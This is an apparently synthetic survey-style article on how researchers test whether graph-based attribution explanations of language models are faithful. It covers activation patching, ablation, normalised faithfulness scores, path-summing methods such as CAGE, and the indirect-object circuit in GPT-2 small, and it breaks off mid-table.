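# Faithfulness of graph-based attribution explanations for neural model outputs

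## Explanations as graphs, and what makes one faithful

A graph-based attribution explanation uses a graph to explain a neural network's output. The nodes represent words in the prompt, parts of the network, or patterns of activity inside it that may have contributed to the output. The edges represent estimated influences of one node on another. The full graph of even a small language model has tens of thousands of edges, so researchers present only the subgraph with the largest estimated influences as the explanation. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

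An explanation of this kind is faithful if it describes what produced the output. Researchers test this by changing something inside the model and comparing the result with what the graph predicts, because inspecting the graph alone can't show whether it is faithful.

### A transformer drawn as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

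What makes this easy to draw as a graph is that the components do not form a simple chain. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and takes its input from that same total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ (leaving out some rescaling steps) as

h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of the attention output and the MLP output,

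where h(0) is the vector for the original token. So the input to any component is a sum with one term for each earlier component. An edge from one component to another is just the first one's term in the second one's input. Because it is a separate term, a researcher can alter it for one receiving component and leave it alone for all the others.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Together with the token input and the output logits, these make 158 nodes. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) counts roughly 32,000 edges between them, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it passes on. This division into nodes is a choice, and whole layers or single neurons could be used instead.

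A circuit is a subgraph of such a component graph, proposed as the part responsible for some behaviour. Readers can't interpret a component label like "layer 9, head 6" until somebody has worked out what that head does. Single neurons are little better, since many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Feature attribution graphs therefore use learned features as nodes. These are patterns of activity, often directions in the space of activations, that correspond to a concept people can name. To get them, researchers train a second network, such as a transcoder, to imitate parts of the first. Token attribution graphs don't represent the inside of the model. Their nodes are tokens or sentences, and an edge is an estimate of how much one piece of text influenced a later one. A simple way to make that estimate is to replace a token with a marker for "nothing here" and record how much the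 output's logit changes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use this method for input tokens in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

The graphs also differ in scope. A component circuit usually describes a whole task, with edge scores averaged over hundreds of similar prompts, while a feature graph usually describes one prompt.

The procedure is much the same for all of them. Researchers score the edges, select a subgraph, and read it as an explanation. They may score edges by intervening on them one at a time or by estimating all the effects at once from gradients. To select the subgraph, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores and drops any that end up leading nowhere. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent living things, instead enlarges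 the circuit step by step until its score passes a preset threshold of 85%. Reading the subgraph is the least mechanical step. Khadka trained a program to find circuits by removing edges, but left the interpretation of each component to people.

Errors can enter at every step. A gradient may give a poor estimate of an edge's strength, a cut-off may exclude edges that matter only in combination, and a label may describe a node inaccurately.

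### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A tidy graph with a dozen labelled nodes is easy to believe, whether or not it reflects what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The standard example is one network trained on human-written explanations to justify another network's decisions. Its justifications will sound right because training rewards that, but nothing ties them to how the other network decided. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case, since people will rely on it. Six years later, Barez and colleagues still complain that researchers often show how understandable their explanations are but pay less attention to whether they are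 faithful.

Cutting a graph down and labelling its nodes make it more convincing without making it more accurate. The labels can mislead even when the graph's numbers are correct. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, an internal variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The variable's estimated influence on the output may be exactly right, but a person who reads the label will still misunderstand what happened.

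Researchers cannot directly measure a model's "true reasoning process", so they use tests instead. The most common test measures behavioural faithfulness by keeping the subgraph, replacing everything outside it, and checking how closely the model's output matches the original. Mechanistic faithfulness is a stronger property. It is how well the graph predicts the effects of interventions on the original model's internals. If the graph has a strong edge from one node to another, suppressing the first should change the second by about the predicted amount. If the graph has only one route from a node to the output, blocking that route should cancel the node's effect.

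Replacing everything outside the subgraph is an intervention, and the graph implies that little will change as a result. A test of behavioural faithfulness therefore checks only one of the many predictions the graph implies, and a graph can pass it even if the others are wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the written reasoning of models that control robots. Its behavioural check is whether the steps of the reasoning are consistent with one another, and a perfect result is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness.

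Madsen and colleagues' stronger standard has two conditions. The change in logit that the attribution predicts must match the observed change within some stated tolerance, and the intervention must be valid, meaning that training prepared the model for the altered state. They build models with interpretability trained in, so they have some stake in a standard that ordinary models rarely meet. Still, the second condition is hard to dismiss. If an intervention puts a model into a state it never encounters in normal use, the output may reflect the unfamiliar state more than the role of the part under study.

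### Activation patching and ablation

The basic intervention is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite a chosen activation, such as the output of one MLP block, with the saved value. If this shifts the model's prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris", that block carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this across the model shows where the information is. Path patching applies the same operation to a single edge, so that only one receiving component gets the altered value.

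Patching traces only the differences between two prompts, so the choice of prompts limits what it can find. Both prompts above are English sentences about where a landmark is, so any component that handles English or location in general behaves the same in both runs, and patching misses it.

Researchers call the prompt that elicits the behaviour "clean" and its altered counterpart "corrupted", and they can patch in either direction. Noising inserts corrupted activations into a run on the clean prompt to see what breaks the behaviour, which tests whether the patched activations are necessary. Denoising inserts clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt to see what restores the behaviour, which tests whether they are sufficient. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, also pairs noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency.

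Noising picks up every part of a mechanism, whereas denoising needs only a cross-section of it to restore the output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head, which carries "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron, which combines it with "Peace". Corrupting either one breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron alone repairs it completely, because the neuron's saved value comes from a run in which the head had already carried "Nobel" forward.

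To ablate a component is to replace its output with something uninformative. There are three common choices of replacement:

- zero ablation puts in zeros;
- mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a set of prompts;
- resample ablation puts in the value the component had on another prompt, which makes it the same thing as noising.

The argument against zero ablation is that zero has no special meaning inside a network. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out that later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant over the reference prompts and removes what varies, so the choice of reference prompts matters. Their task was indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing "When Mary and John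 went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Every such prompt repeats one name, so averaging over these prompts would preserve the fact that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names.

An average of many activations may be a value that no real prompt produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeats this argument from Chan and colleagues in favour of using values from another real prompt. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue instead that values from a similar prompt retain traces of the original information, so a circuit can seem to work alone while the supposedly disabled parts still help it. They hold that only setting a component's activations to zero removes it completely. Both concerns seem legitimate, since zeros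 may break the model for irrelevant reasons and resampled values may not remove enough. Faithfulness scores can change a great deal with the type of ablation.

### Putting a number on it

To score any of this, researchers need a measure of the behaviour. They usually use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". It suits transformers because each component adds to the residual stream, and these contributions sum almost directly in the logits. Taking the difference also cancels out anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that only detects that a name should come next.

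The normalised faithfulness score compares three logit differences:

F = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" and "corrupted" are the full model's values on the two prompts. "Circuit" is the value on the clean prompt when the circuit works normally and everything outside it is replaced.

In an invented example, the full model's logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") is 4 on the clean prompt. On a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink, "John" leads by the same amount, so the difference is −4 and the gap between the prompts is 8. If the circuit alone reaches 2, then F = (2 + 4) / 8 = 0.75. F is 1 if the circuit matches the full model's result on the clean prompt, and 0 if it only matches the result on the corrupted prompt.

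The score depends heavily on the baseline. A circuit that cannot tell the two names apart has a logit difference of 0, but its score is (0 + 4) / 8 = 0.5, which could be misread as explaining half of the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues also give a simpler sufficiency score, the circuit's value divided by the full model's. On that measure, the circuit above drops from 0.75 to 0.5, and the one that cannot tell the names apart drops from 0.5 to 0. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the formula, the corrupted prompts and the replacement values all match.

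F can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the circuit's logit difference is 5, for example, then F = 9 / 8, or about 1.13, and the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does. This happens when the circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these negative components as an unsolved problem for judging circuits, because a circuit with half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can look like a full recovery. A score above 1 is therefore also an error, and Wu and colleagues report the distance from 1, which penalises scores above and below 1 equally.

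If the circuit falls to −5, F is −0.125, and the circuit favours the wrong name more strongly than the full model does on the corrupted prompt. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a negative value as a real inversion of the behaviour, not a measurement fault. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes a GPT-2 circuit for a three-person version of the IOI task that scores −0.85 on the same kind of prompt used to find it.

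Extreme values can also come from a small denominator. If a circuit misses the full model's logit difference by 0.6, F drops by 0.075 when the gap between clean and corrupted is 8, but by 2 when the gap is 0.3. Wu and colleagues attribute the worst scores on individual prompts largely to such small gaps, where the full model hardly distinguishes the two prompts. Seth and colleagues do not report a score when the gap is close to zero. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* computes F for each pair of prompts and then takes the mean, so a few pairs with tiny gaps can change the result substantially.

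That study also patches in the other direction, running the corrupted prompt and inserting the values of the circuit's edges from the clean run. The formula looks the same, but the inserted values come from a run in which the entire model was working, as with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example. So a score of 85% here is weaker evidence that the circuit can produce the behaviour on its own.

Some researchers drop the logit difference and compare the whole distribution over next tokens by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Khadka uses 1 − KL / KL(cut), where KL(cut) is the divergence with every edge cut. Because a divergence is never negative, this score cannot exceed 1, so overshooting does not improve a circuit's score. But KL divergence also counts changes unrelated to the task. Yu and colleagues object to this and prefer plain accuracy,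 which measures whether the isolated circuit still chooses the right answer.

### What else a circuit should satisfy

A high F indicates that a circuit is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour remains when the rest of the model is replaced. To test whether the circuit is necessary, one ablates it, leaves the rest of the model intact, and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Khadka ran both tests, using random subgraphs with the same number of edges as a control. For seven behaviours that the search program was not trained on, ablating the circuit destroyed the behaviour, and the random subgraphs failed to reproduce it. This is decent evidence that these circuits contain something important, but it does not show that every edge in them matters, since removing several hundred edges at once will destroy a behaviour even if only a few of them were needed.

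Wang and colleagues introduced two further criteria to deal with what these tests miss. Completeness asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Minimality asks whether it contains anything irrelevant. Write L for the average logit difference, M for the full model, C for the circuit, and C∖K for the circuit with some set of nodes K knocked out. The circuit is complete if

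|L(C∖K) − L(M∖K)|

is small for every set K inside C. In other words, circuit and model should match when both are intact, and they should go on matching as one damages them in the same way. The circuit is minimal if, for every node v in it, there is some set K of the other nodes for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

|L(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − L(C∖K)|.

K is needed because a node may matter only when others are disabled. The number of subsets doubles with each added node, so researchers can't check every K in a circuit of realistic size and instead sample subsets or search for counterexamples. Yu and colleagues consider random sampling unreliable and use a simpler test of completeness, in which removing the whole circuit should reduce performance to chance. When they removed circuits found by earlier patching methods, the rest of the model often still performed the task adequately.

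### Two paths, either of which is enough

An example adapted from Wang and colleagues shows why one test is not enough. Suppose a model has two separate paths, A and B, from the prompt to the answer. Both are active on every clean prompt, and either alone produces the full logit difference of 4. The difference is −4 when both are knocked out.

Suppose someone proposes path A as the circuit. If we keep A and replace everything else, the logit difference is still 4, so F = 1 and the explanation is perfect by the sufficiency test. But if we remove A from the intact model, path B produces the answer by itself. The logit difference stays at 4, so A contributes nothing by the necessity test.

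| Proposed circuit | Logit difference, circuit alone | F | Logit difference, circuit removed | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | no | yes |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | no | yes |
| A and B | 4 | 1 | −4 | yes | yes |

Both results are correct, because the two tests measure different things and A is sufficient but not necessary. Completeness shows which explanation is better. Let K be path A. Removing K from the circuit that contains only A leaves an empty circuit, which yields −4, while the model without A still yields 4, a mismatch of 8. The circuit with both paths has no such mismatch for any K. It also passes minimality, because removing A changes the output once B has been removed, even though removing A alone does not.

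The direction of patching also matters here. Heimersheim and Nanda analyze this arrangement as an OR gate. Corrupting one path at a time in a clean run reveals neither path, because the other is enough to preserve the output, while restoring one path at a time in a corrupted run reveals both. If the model needed A and B together, as in an AND gate, the results would be reversed, and restoring them singly would find nothing. A researcher who scores edges with only one of these interventions can therefore miss an entire mechanism before selecting a circuit. Ranking the finished circuits by F alone then gives no grounds for choosing between A, B and the pair, since all three score exactly 1.

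## Graphs over tokens: tracing a chain of reasoning back to the prompt

A token attribution graph, whose nodes are pieces of text, is meant to show which parts of the prompt led to an answer. This is hard when the model writes out its reasoning first. A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a prompt describes 3 boxes of 4 pens and 2 loose pens, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 + 2 = 14". When it writes 14, it can work from the 12 already in the text and may hardly use the 3 and the 4. An explanation based only on the prompt's direct influence on the last line would then miss the 3 and the 4, even though the 12 was calculated from them.

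### Attention rollout and attention flow

Researchers were following influence along paths before models reasoned at length in text. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, did it across the layers of a network. An attention weight shows how strongly one position draws on another in the layer below. But in the upper layers each position already holds a mixture from many tokens, so a high weight on a position reveals little about the token that originally stood there. Their graph has a node for every token position at every layer, with the attention weights, averaged over heads, as edges. The residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, so they mix each layer's attention matrix W equally with the identity matrix:

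A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Attention rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes along an edge. A path's weight is the product of its edge weights, and a token's influence on a later position is the sum of the weights of all paths between them, computed by multiplying the layers' matrices. Attention flow treats the weights as capacities and computes the most that could pass between the two positions. A path with edge weights of 0.5 and 0.4 carries 0.2 under rollout and 0.4 under flow.

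Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the right class changed. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. For a larger pretrained model, they compared the three measures with gradients instead, and all three correlations were between 0.09 and 0.14.

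They also cautioned that the methods rest on many simplifying assumptions. Their model could attend in both directions. In models that generate text, later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, so both methods would favour the start of the input. *AtMan* (2023), which adapts rollout to generative models, reports large artefacts at the last two patches of an image. It also notes that rollout ignores the output distribution and that attention flow takes too much computation for large language models. More recently, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" to mean only what the rollout matrices encode, not how the hidden states evolve.

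### Summing paths through generated text

CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) sums paths through the text instead of through the layers. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, start from a base attribution method, which can be any technique that scores how much each earlier token influenced one generated token. They apply it to every generated token and put the scores in a table T, with one row for each. They then set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its sum:

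A(i, j) = max(T(i, j), 0) / sum over k of max(T(i, k), 0)

A(i, j) is the weight of the edge from token j to token i. The weights into each generated token are nonnegative and sum to 1.

Take an invented example with two prompt tokens, p1 and p2, and two generated tokens, g1 and then g2.

| | from p1 | from p2 | from g1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores for g1 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Raw scores for g2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
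| Edge weights into g1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Edge weights into g2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

We explain g2 by multiplying the weights along each path from a prompt token and adding the products. The only path from p1 goes through g1, so its total is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. p2 has a direct edge of 0.25 and a path through g1 worth 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so its total is 0.4, and the prompt's shares sum to 1.

A long answer has far too many paths to list, but matrices take care of them. If A covers all the tokens, with rows of zeros for the prompt, then A² contains the sums over all two-edge paths, A³ over all three-edge paths, and so on. Influence runs only forward through the text, so no path is longer than the text and the series stops:

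Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

In the example, the row of Y for g2 contains 0.6 for p1, 0.4 for p2 and 0.75 for g1. To explain several generated tokens together, one adds their rows. Researchers at Anthropic use a similar sum over paths in graphs of learned features.

Walker and Ewetz call the older approach row attribution. It takes the raw scores for the output tokens, discards those assigned to other generated tokens, and adds up the rest. For g2, this leaves scores of −1 for p1 and 1 for p2, so p2 gets all the credit and p1 appears to count against the output. CAGE ranks p1 first because p1 largely determined g1 and g1 largely determined g2.

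Normalising the rows gives every generated token a total influence of 1, even if the model would have written it almost regardless of the context. The normalised graph therefore doesn't show whether a token depended heavily on the prompt or hardly at all.

### How Walker and Ewetz tested it

They compared CAGE with row attribution for five base methods on four models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion). They used sentences as nodes to reduce computation. The prompts came from three sets. In Facts, the model has to list three of nine given claims. Math consists of word problems padded with copies of "Unrelated sentence." MorehopQA questions require combining several facts from a long passage.

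The main measures were two deletion tests. RISE removes prompt sentences one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and tracks the probability of the original output. The score is the area under the resulting probability curve. A lower score is better because deleting the most important sentences first should make the probability drop early. Say a prompt has three sentences and we scale the probability to run from 1 to 0. If a ranking produces the values 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the area is 0.3. The reverse ranking might produce 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0, with an area of 0.7.

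RISE uses only the ranking of the sentences, while MAS also uses the sizes of their scores. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define MAS as the area under r + |r − m|, where r is the scaled probability after each deletion and m is the share of attribution on the remaining sentences. If the top sentence has 70% of the attribution and deleting it removes 70% of the probability, the penalty |r − m| is zero at that step.

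CAGE beat row attribution in all 120 deletion comparisons. The average improvement was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math, and the largest was 37%.

On Math they also measured attribution coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that receive a roughly equal share of the attribution. With four relevant sentences, an equal share is 25%, and a sentence counts as covered if it gets between 12.5% and 37.5%. CAGE scored higher in 17 of the 20 coverage comparisons, with an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134%. The "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract is this average coverage gain, and the gains in the deletion tests were much smaller.

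The results for Qwen 3 8B on Math show how much depends on the base method.

| Base method | RISE, row attribution | RISE, CAGE | Coverage, row attribution | Coverage, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.218 | 0.406 | 0.399 |
| Context length probing | 0.161 | 0.158 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.202 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.436 |
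| Perturbation | 0.195 | 0.154 | 0.230 | 0.425 |

Perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures the drop in the output's log-probability. Context length probing makes the same replacement but measures the change in the whole distribution over next tokens. ReAGent substitutes plausible text from another model. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a line from an uninformative input to the real one. The graph helps ReAGent and perturbation a lot and the other three only a little.

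The best explanation also depends on which of the two measures is used. ReAGent with CAGE has the lowest RISE, and integrated gradients has the highest coverage. Coverage compares the explanation with a person's view of which sentences ought to matter, and assumes those sentences matter about equally. That is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, as the opening section defines them. If the model ignored a relevant sentence and still answered correctly, a faithful explanation would give that sentence little weight and so have lower coverage.

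### What the deletion tests leave out

Suppose a different graph for the two-token example had p1 and p2 influence g2 directly, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and g1 not influence it at all. The prompt totals would be the same as before, so RISE and MAS would be too. But in the original graph the model relied mostly on its own earlier output to produce g2, while in the new one it didn't use that output. To find out which graph is right, one would have to change g1 and see what happens to g2.

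Deletion tests therefore check the ranking of prompt sentences (and, with MAS, their shares), but they don't check individual edges or intermediate nodes. CAGE's better rankings suggest that the edges between generated sentences carry real information, because row attribution uses the same scores without those edges. This supports the edges only indirectly and as a group, so a particular path in the graph could still be wrong.

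The altered prompts are also a concern because Walker and Ewetz replace deleted sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text. By the later steps, the prompt consists mostly of these tokens. The model has probably seen very little like this in training, and Madsen and colleagues' validity condition was meant to exclude such inputs. Both methods are tested on the same kind of damaged prompt, so the comparison between them is fairer than either score alone, but a sentence that matters in a damaged prompt need not matter in an intact one. The perturbation method also has an advantage in this test because it scores each sentence by making the same replacement that the test makes.

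Walker and Ewetz say that CAGE is an abstraction and not "a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation". They defend its linear path sums as common practice in the field. But they also interpret the deletion results as evidence that CAGE better captures the model's causal reasoning. That claim needs evidence about the intermediate steps, which these tests don't provide.

### Whether negative influence can be dropped

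CAGE clips negative scores, which removes all effects where a piece of text makes an output less likely. Walker and Ewetz accept that these effects can be informative, but they argue that multiplying negative weights along paths makes signs flip back and forth, lets magnitudes grow out of control and cancels real influence. They point out that some older attribution methods suppress negative signals for similar reasons.

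Clipping can change the ranking, though. Suppose we keep the signs in the example and divide each row by the sum of its absolute values. The edges into g2 become −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The totals are −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.28 for p1 and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 for p2. This puts p2 first, whereas CAGE put p1 first by 0.6 to 0.4.

The paper's evidence comes from 100 MorehopQA prompts with Qwen 3 8B. With perturbation as the base method, RISE (lower is better) was 0.186 for the full version of CAGE, 0.212 without row normalisation, and 0.214 without normalisation or clipping. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from dropping normalisation. Walker and Ewetz describe the decline as consistent, but with attention × integrated gradients, the version without normalisation did slightly better than the full one (0.346 against 0.351). They did not test a version that keeps the signs and still normalises,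 as in the calculation above. Their case for normalising seems reasonable, but they have little evidence for clipping.

Signed scores can be stable if the method accounts for every part of a measured change. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen tokens masked, then measures the difference in log-probability of the same response. It works backwards through the network, dividing that difference among the inputs of each operation. To do this, it replaces the slope at one point, which ordinary backpropagation uses, with the slope of the line between the two runs, meaning the change in output divided by the change in input. The token scores can be positive or negative, and they sum to the measured difference. Some of the division is set by convention, such as splitting the joint effect equally when two multiplied quantities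 both change.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE (lower is better) of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On MATH it scored 0.232, against 0.349 for FlashTrace, a method that traces influence back through generated tokens in a limited number of steps. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that ask for several items at once, scoring 0.352 against DeltaTrace's 0.429 on the hardest. The comparison does not include CAGE, and DeltaTrace gives totals for the prompt tokens but does not show the route through the reasoning. Still, the results show that a method can keep negative influence and do well on deletion tests.

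### Images and long conversations

Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, extends the path sum to models that reason about images. Its formula, with the default settings, is

R = (I − W)⁻¹ − I,

which is algebraically the same as W(I − W)⁻¹. The edges come from inside the model. For each pair of tokens, VTRACE measures how well the information that attention carries from the earlier token lines up with the total attention update at the later one, and discards negative values. It then divides the whole matrix by its largest entry, where CAGE divides each row by its sum. The weights into a token can therefore add up to more than 1, and many long paths together can outweigh a direct edge. A last step rescales the image scores against the text scores, according to how much the response's log-probability falls when the image or the text is masked.

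In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a police officer's cap is important evidence for the answer. Direct attribution ranks the relevant image patch 164th of 176. Following only the strongest path raises it to 51st, and summing all paths raises it to 2nd. Over six visual reasoning benchmarks, with image and text tokens ranked together, VTRACE reduced the RISE deletion score (lower is better) by 18% relative to earlier methods. When Yuan and colleagues removed the multi-step paths from VTRACE, the average deletion score rose from 0.187 to 0.273, which is good evidence that indirect paths improve the ranking of input tokens.

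These tests keep the response fixed and score all of it, including the reasoning. If a path runs from an image patch to a reasoning step and then to the answer, blurring the patch can make the reasoning step less probable, which tests the first edge. But the step remains in the text the model reads, so the edge from the step to the answer is not tested.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces paths through whole conversations, using turns as nodes, and its evaluation scores individual edges. It starts with a claim in the model's reply, uses a base attribution method to find up to three earlier turns that the claim depended on, and repeats the process for each of those turns. A branch ends when it reaches something the user or the system wrote. If it reaches the result of a tool call, a fixed rule sends it to the turn that made the call.

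In an airline example, the model tells a customer that travel insurance will give a full refund. A single pass of attribution gives its highest score to the tool result confirming the cancellation, which contains nothing about eligibility for insurance. The recursive version traces the answer back to the customer's stated health reason and to the user ID used to look up the insurance record.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims in 685 conversations, each with a reference graph. Source recall, the share of original sources a method finds, rose from 11–38% with a single pass to 82–94% with Tokengeist. Edge F1, which penalizes both missing and spurious edges, rose by 23 to 44 points with the two strongest base methods. The fixed rule for tool results accounts for a third to a half of the gain in edge F1 but almost none of the gain in source recall.

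The difficulty here is the reference graphs, which language models produced, with people reviewing samples and settling some disagreements. Tang and colleagues state that the scores do not measure agreement with the model's internal causal graph. In one of the two sets of conversations, the main results come from small open models reading transcripts that GPT-4.1 generated, though the gains persisted when models traced their own output. But source recall on that set also rose from 39.8% to 76.5% when the recursive approach was applied to a base method that compares only the meanings of turns and reads no model internals. So a method can do well on much of this benchmark by finding where information first appeared in the conversation. If the same fact appears in two places, the benchmark can't establish which one the model used.

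### Removing steps from the reasoning

A more direct way to test intermediate nodes is to intervene on them. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the prompt and the response into units such as sentences and delete them one at a time. After each deletion they run the remaining text through the model once and record the log-probability of every later unit. They then fit a linear model, called AttriCoT, for each unit of the response:

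log-probability of unit t = γ + sum of the weights of the earlier units that are present

With one deletion at a time and no regularisation, the weight of a unit is the drop in log-probability when that unit is deleted. A single set of runs covers all pairs, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of units.

To test the weights, Wei and colleagues took each unit of the response, removed up to 20% of the earlier units, choosing those AttriCoT ranked highest, and measured how far the unit's log-probability fell. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and larger is better. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 231 for a distilled Llama model, while Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks one sentence at a time, scored 196. When they asked the Llama model itself to rank the units, its rankings scored at most 107. AttriCoT led in nearly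 all combinations of five datasets and four models. The margins were sometimes tiny, and on a set of logic puzzles Thought Anchors was slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B (292.4 to 291.7).

This is stronger evidence about reasoning steps than a prompt deletion test gives, because the intervention changes the steps themselves. But as with the two paths in the opening section, if a model writes an intermediate result twice, deleting either copy changes little. Wei and colleagues also tried adding deletions of random pairs, which raised the Llama score only from 231 to 232. A linear model can't represent "either copy is enough", so extra deletions can't fully solve the problem.

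The later text also stays fixed after a deletion, although the model might have rewritten the missing step or taken another route if it had continued by itself. Wei and colleagues study one particular text. They distinguish this from studying how a step changes the range of continuations, which requires generating new ones and takes much more computation. They do not examine the model's internal mechanisms.

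Some token graphs do draw on those mechanisms. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced influence between transcoder features and added it up by token position. They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets, where a model answered questions using retrieved documents. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, while in those for incorrect answers the influence was concentrated on a few nodes. These differences may help detect errors, but they are only correlations between a graph's shape and whether the answer is correct. A graph could predict errors well even if many of its edges were inaccurate.

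Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried token graphs on failures from ordinary benchmarks. They attributed the logit difference between a wrong token and a correct alternative to earlier tokens and layers. This required a clear point of error and a replacement token that put the model back on course, which they found in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The graphs were informative for some of these selected cases but not others, and the researchers concluded that the method is "not universally applicable".

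### Explaining a stand-in for the model

Another approach is to train a second, simpler network on graphs of the text and explain that network instead. In *From Text to Graph*, Yáñez-Romero, Montoyo and colleagues (2025) did this for BERT, an older language model that they fine-tuned to classify news topics and the sentiment of film reviews. They parsed each sentence into a tree whose nodes are words and grammatical phrases, and used BERT to compute a vector for each node. They then trained a graph neural network, which updates each node using its neighbours, to reproduce BERT's classifications from these trees.

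A tool called SubgraphX selects the explanation by searching for a small connected piece of the tree that preserves the graph network's classification. It scores candidates with Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over different combinations of the other parts. In the reported settings, the selected piece has at most two nodes. Its fidelity is high if the graph network gives it a score close to that of the whole tree.

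All of these measurements concern the graph network. Its F1 score on news topics was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for BERT, but on sentiment the scores were 0.85 and 0.92, so the two networks must disagree about some sentences. They may also reach the same answer for different reasons. In BERT, every token can attend to every other token, while the graph network passes information along the branches of a grammar tree. The graph network also starts from vectors that BERT computed from the full sentence, so the node for one word may contain information about the other words.

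The selected subgraph may therefore explain the graph network faithfully but BERT poorly. A simple test would be to remove the selected words from the sentence, run BERT again, and compare the change in its output with the change from removing other words.

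## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small: one circuit, many scores

The nodes of a component circuit are parts of the original model, so it avoids the problem of explaining a stand-in. The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. On IOI prompts, the model scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three steps: it finds all the names so far (Mary, John and John in the earlier example, where John gives Mary a drink), discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one.

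### The heads and their roles

The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, here John.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
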